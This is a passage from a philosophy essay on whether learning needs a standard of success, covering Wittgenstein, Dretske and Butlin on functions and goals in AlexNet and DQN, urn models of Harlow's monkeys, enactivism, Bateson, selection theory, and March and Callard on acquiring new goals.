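3. Such a learner can't be right or wrong, and so can't have learned to follow a rule.

The diarist might try to check his impression against his memory of earlier occasions. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

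The comparison with newspapers does not at first fit a language model trained on majority votes among its own answers, because while the answers still vary, agreement between them is some evidence that they are correct. The comparison becomes accurate once the model gives the same answer to every question.

The argument shows that a learner needs a check independent of its present verdict. A success signal could provide this check, but so could another person, a ruler or a written record. The argument also doesn't apply to every change of rules. Elsewhere in the book, Wittgenstein describes people playing about with a ball in a field, and asks whether there are also games in which we make up and alter the rules as we go along. Once the players agree that the ball mustn't touch the ground, one of them can break the rule. But they weren't right or wrong to adopt it, and they now have a game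 they didn't have before.

### Standards that come from a history

The philosopher Fred Dretske, whose theory Butlin applies to machine learning, would explain the bird's mistake by its past. A state in the bird's visual system was correlated with red pellets, and the bird learned to peck when in that state, partly because of the correlation. The state thereby acquired the job of indicating pellets, and when a bead sets it off, it does that job badly. The general argument is:

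1. Whether a state is correct depends on what it is for.
2. What it is for depends on why the system came to use it.
3. Learning from feedback can supply the reason, because it preserves states and connections that have the right effects.
4. A history of learning can therefore give a system standards of correctness that nobody assigned to it.

Only some kinds of history give rise to functions. Butlin repeats a counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a leaking gas hose poisons anyone who comes to repair it. The leak persists because of its effects, but poisoning people isn't its function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in holding that natural selection and learning from feedback do give rise to functions, since both are ways complex systems come to produce certain outcomes reliably.

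He then separates two kinds of standard by comparing two well-known systems.

| | AlexNet, which labels photos | DQN, which plays Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each output | The correct label | The change in the score and the next screen |
| Do its outputs affect what it sees next? | No | Yes |
| What it learns to do | Give a better label for each photo | Reach situations from which it can score |
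| Standard it acquires, according to Butlin | A function | A goal |

DQN can learn that a move is worth making even if it scores nothing at the time. It estimates the value *Q* of each action *a* in each state *s*, and adjusts the estimate in proportion to

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is the action that looks best there, and *γ* discounts later rewards. Suppose a move earns nothing but leads to a state whose best action DQN values at 10. If *γ* is 0.9 and DQN currently values the move at 4, the expression equals 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so its estimate rises. Credit for later points passes back to the moves that made them possible.

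Butlin holds that a system has goals only if it learned to choose outputs based on their consequences. He accepts the surprising implication that if engineers trained a second network on a record of an expert player's moves until it played identically, it would have no goal, because its training took no account of what the moves led to.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected by asking why the link between state and behaviour has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. Butlin answers that thermostats would otherwise count as agents, but he grants that a full defence would need more. Bickhard objects that a frog knows nothing about the history of its fly detectors, so it can't use that history to discover that it has snapped at a pebble. Dretske's supporters can agree and add that people are often wrong without being able to know it.

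In Dretske's argument, the bird's visual state had no function until the bird learned to use it, so the standard set by that function came from the learning and can't have been required for it. The learning did need feedback, in this case palatable food, but that is because Dretske and Butlin consider learning from feedback. Butlin explicitly leaves unsupervised learning aside, so his account doesn't rule out learners that add categories without feedback.

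### Custom and learning how to learn

David Hume thought that we can't justify our expectations about the future by reasoning, and that we form them by "custom". Torsell and Barrett, in *Learning How to Learn by Self-Tuning Reinforcement*, take custom to be reinforcement, in which success strengthens a behaviour and failure weakens it. They suggest that animals can also learn better ways of learning like this. One could build a general argument on their reading:

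1. Custom, and not reasoning, is what gives us new expectations.
2. Custom is reinforcement by success and failure.
3. Learning how to learn is custom applied to one's own ways of learning.
4. Learning at both levels therefore depends on success and failure.

The second premise is doubtful as a reading of Hume. In the passage that Torsell and Barrett quote, he defines custom by "the repetition of any particular act or operation" and doesn't mention reward. The psychologist Edward Thorndike later distinguished two laws of animal learning, the law of effect, by which satisfaction strengthens a response, and the law of exercise, by which repetition also strengthens it. Hume's definition is closer to the law of exercise. For example, someone who has often felt heat near a flame will expect heat from the next one, whether or not she wants to be warm.

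Torsell and Barrett test the idea of learning how to learn on Harlow's experiment with eight rhesus monkeys. Each of the 344 problems used a new pair of objects, such as a handkerchief and a small pillow, and food was always under the same object throughout a problem. At first the monkeys improved gradually within each problem. By the end, they usually needed only one trial to learn which object had the food. If they found food, they stayed with that object, and otherwise they switched.

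In the first of two models, a simulated monkey starts with an urn containing one ball for each object and chooses by drawing a ball. It adds balls of the type it drew after a success and removes some after a failure, with fractions allowed. The amounts it adds and removes both grow by 0.0004 on every trial, regardless of the outcome. The following figures are based on Harlow's schedule of 3,808 trials and apply to a monkey that attends to the objects and has just made its first choice in a new problem.

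| | At the beginning | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Balls added after a success | 1 | About 2.5 |
| Balls removed after a failure | 0.25 | About 1.8 |
| Chance of repeating a successful choice | 67% | 78% |
| Chance of repeating a failed choice | 43% | Almost 0% |

The average gap between the model's success rate and the real monkeys' never exceeded six percentage points in any block of problems.

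The second model adjusts the amounts according to results. For example, if the simulated monkey repeats a successful choice and succeeds again, the model adds more balls after future successes. If the repeated choice fails, it adds fewer. Over the last hundred problems in each of 1,000 runs, this model averaged 92.9% success, close to the 95% that a perfect stay-or-switch learner would achieve. In 47 runs it stayed below 90%, nearly always because it had learned to choose by position rather than by object.

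Torsell and Barrett find the second model more convincing because they expect a learner's ways of learning to change with experience. But the first model fits Harlow's results well, even though nothing in it evaluates the growing amounts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the monkeys needed a success signal to change how they learned. They did need one to find the food, and signals of failure were as important as signals of success. The monkeys reached about 97% accuracy on the second trial, but a learner that ignored failure could reach at most 75%, because after a wrong first guess it could only guess again.

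### Staying alive

Enactivists hold that mind and life are continuous, and some of them derive the learner's standards from its need to stay alive:

1. A living thing exists only as long as it keeps renewing the conditions it depends on.
2. Some events are therefore good or bad for it, whatever an observer thinks.
3. Learning, as opposed to mere change, has to be better or worse for the learner.
4. Only something with its own existence at stake can learn in the full sense.

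On this view, pecking the bead is a mistake because beads don't nourish the bird. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo adds that survival alone gives an all-or-nothing standard. For some living conditions to be better than others, the organism has to detect when it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and act to avoid them. Ashby's homeostat also responds to limits, but Ashby chose them, and the machine doesn't fall apart if it exceeds them.

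Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, criticises the enactivists for neglecting representation, but he also derives norms from self-maintenance. A candle flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporises wax, and draws in fresh oxygen. A bacterium can do more because it has alternatives. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and tumbles and sets off again when the concentration falls. Swimming on helps to maintain the bacterium in the first situation and harms it in the second. Bickhard, unlike Dretske, doesn't think these norms depend on history. He thinks the heart of a lion that popped into existence a moment ago would already serve a function.

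Hume famously denied that we can derive an "ought" from an "is". Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, replies that the standard argument for this assumes we can always replace a new term with a definition in old terms, which implicit definitions don't allow. In the mathematician David Hilbert's geometry, for instance, the axioms define "point" and "line" only through their relations to each other. If Bickhard is right, one argument against deriving norms from facts fails, but this doesn't by itself produce a norm. A house fire also maintains itself, and it will go out if it runs out of oxygen, but calling that a failure is a further step. Bickhard can say that it is a failure relative to the fire's persistence, but it is a success by the firefighters' standard.

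The third premise is also too narrow. People learn chess openings that won't help them survive, and they learn to smoke. Some enactivists, including Di Paolo, answer that habits are self-maintaining too, because a habit fades if the person stops acting on it. A habit can then have its own standard of success, but by that standard whatever keeps a smoker smoking is a success.

### Premises that no outcome contradicts

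Bateson also thought that much of what we learn sustains itself, but he drew a different conclusion. He held that what an organism acquires in Learning II is a way of dividing up events, which is no more correct or incorrect than a picture someone sees in an inkblot. In his example, an organism that expects its actions to bring rewards tries another action when one fails, and no number of failures refutes its general outlook. Similarly, people who practise magic don't give up their magical view of events when a spell fails. Bateson called such premises self-validating because they lead to behaviour that shapes events to fit them. He suggested that if a porpoise hates its trainer, pain from the trainer may reinforce the hatred by confirming it.

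This gives an argument against the need for a standard:

1. People and animals learn such premises from experience.
2. No outcome counts, for them, as a failure of the premise.
3. Some learning therefore has no standard of success.

But an animal's premise may be false even if the animal never discovers this. The animal that came out of its Pavlovian experiments expecting food whatever it did is wrong if food now depends on its actions, but it doesn't try the actions that would show this. The island agent that recorded jumping as useless was in the same position. Such premises can be tested, though these learners don't test them. Bateson's argument needs premises that can't be tested at all, and his experimental examples mostly involve testable ones. For example, an animal that copes better with each reversal of two stimuli is learning something that its success rate reflects.

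The Pavlovian case does support a weaker conclusion. In the original experiments, the food didn't indicate whether any of the animal's actions had succeeded, yet the animal formed a new expectation. One can reply that the food's arrival confirmed or corrected the animal's predictions. The disagreement is then about whether fit to data is evaluative.

### Whether the thesis is true by definition

Someone determined to find a standard of success behind every case of learning usually can. The standard may be a reward, a prediction or, failing those, whatever made the learner keep one change and not another. The worry is that if "evaluation" covers anything with that effect, the claim that learning needs evaluation becomes true but uninformative.

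In *Without Miracles*, Gary Cziko considers the charge that selection theories of knowledge are true by definition. He accepts that one can state such a theory that way, like the statement that a bachelor is an unmarried male. He replies that this wouldn't make it false, and that one can also state it in a way that evidence could refute. He cites Campbell's claim that blind variation and selective retention are fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge".

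Bickhard and Campbell use the idea of selection broadly enough to include the growth of a crystal, where molecules that happen to arrive in the right position stay attached. They also include the gravel at the side of a road. Passing tyres throw stones in all directions, but a stone stays where it lands only at the edge. If each passing car has a 1% chance of knocking a particular stone to the edge, the chance that it is there after 500 cars is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The gravel's position regularly fits the movement of the traffic, even though nothing has evaluated the stones.

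If this counts as selection, then selection doesn't require evaluation, and Campbell's argument can't establish that learning does. But if selection requires a signal that the system uses to grade its alternatives, then not all revision involves selection, because a learner that opens categories by the restaurant rule and keeps them all revises its choice space without selecting among them.

A theory of selection can still have definite content. In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling proposed that an antibody gets its shape by folding around the foreign substance it binds to. According to the rival theory of Niels Jerne and Macfarlane Burnet, the body makes a great variety of antibodies in advance and then multiplies those that happen to bind. Both theories explain why antibodies fit, but they differ on whether the variety comes first, and later research supported Jerne and Burnet. A claim about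 learners can be definite in the same way if it specifies which alternatives the learner produces, when it produces them, and which signal determines what it keeps.

### The regress of standards

Suppose the thesis does have content, and every revision that counts as learning needs a standard. A difficulty then arises because learners can revise their standards too:

1. A learner revises a choice space, in the sense that counts as learning, only if some standard favours the change.
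2. A learner's standards can themselves form a choice space, as when it chooses among goals.
3. To revise one standard by learning, it therefore needs another, and to revise that one it needs a third.
4. No learner has an infinite supply of standards.

The chain has to end somewhere, and there are three ways it can.

| How the chain ends | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| In a fixed standard | The game scores used to discover Disco57 | The system can't learn that it is pursuing the wrong thing |
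| In a circle | A commuter judges routes by a target time, and adjusts the target to the times she achieves | The standards can drift together |
| In an unevaluated change | A mutation alters which foods an animal finds palatable | The standard has changed, but not by learning as premise 1 defines it |

Engineers usually choose a fixed standard, and enactivists can treat survival as one. This is consistent, but it means the learner didn't learn its most basic standard. People also seem able to revise the standard of survival, as when someone comes to think a cause is worth dying for.

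Using standards to revise each other is circular, but not always viciously so. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared us to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea and can replace a plank only while standing on others. The commuter could use how tired she feels on arriving to question her target time, and her target time to question whether being tired matters. This works to the extent that the standards are independent.

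In Campbell's own account, according to Principia Cybernetica, a selector that has survived earlier tests can itself vary, so the standards evolve along with what they select. Bickhard and Campbell also trace all guidance back to luck or earlier selection, so the chain begins with variations that happened to persist without anyone applying a standard to them. Premise 1 can hold only if we don't call those first steps learning.

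### Changing a goal without already having the next one

The regress looks most worrying if a learner has to judge a change by some standard before making it. The learner could instead make the change and judge it afterwards. The organisation theorist James March defended something like this in "The Technology of Foolishness" (1971). He objected to the assumption in theories of choice that people have their goals before they act. We expect children to discover new interests by doing things, and March saw no reason to assume adults are different. He recommended treating goals as hypotheses and setting aside time for play, in which people temporarily relax their usual rules and act in ways they can't justify by their existing standards.

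Suppose a town library that aims to lend as many books as possible lets its staff do whatever interests them for a month. They start lending drills and ladders, and book loans fall. The month was a failure by the library's original standard, but the staff may find that they care about being useful to their neighbours in other ways. March thought people could properly judge such an experiment by what they have come to think important as well as by what they set out to achieve.

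Play may still involve a standard. The library may have allowed it in the hope of finding better goals, which is itself a goal. But that hope gave the staff no reason to choose lending drills over giving concerts, so the new goal didn't follow from it. A more serious problem is that if the staff judge each experiment only by the goals they got from it, nearly every experiment will pass. Whatever they do will seem right, which again raises Wittgenstein's question about what "right" could mean here. March partly avoids this problem by making play temporary. When the month is over, the library still has a budget and readers who want books, and the staff have to pursue the new goal alongside these existing demands.

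The philosopher Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes a learner who is already trying to reach a new standard. A student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, which mostly bores her. She might get through a symphony by promising herself chocolate, but chocolate alone would give her no reason to listen well. If she already valued the music as a music lover does, she wouldn't need the class. Callard calls the student's reason "proleptic", meaning that she acts on a value she grasps only in part and knows that her grasp is inadequate.

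This offers a way out of the regress. The student can't justify the change by her present tastes, since she still prefers a pop song to the symphony. But the change isn't arbitrary, because she judges herself by the standard she is trying to acquire. When the symphony bores her, she can take her boredom as a sign that she isn't yet hearing what is there. Her standard becomes clearer as she learns, so she doesn't need a complete standard at the start or a further one to justify it.

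However, a recruit to a cult may treat his doubts the same way, as signs that he hasn't yet understood the leader's teaching. Callard's account explains how someone can reasonably work towards a value she doesn't yet have, but her sense that she falls short of it isn't evidence that it is worth having. The student has some checks that don't depend on her enthusiasm. For example, her teacher can play a passage and ask her whether the opening theme has come back in another key.
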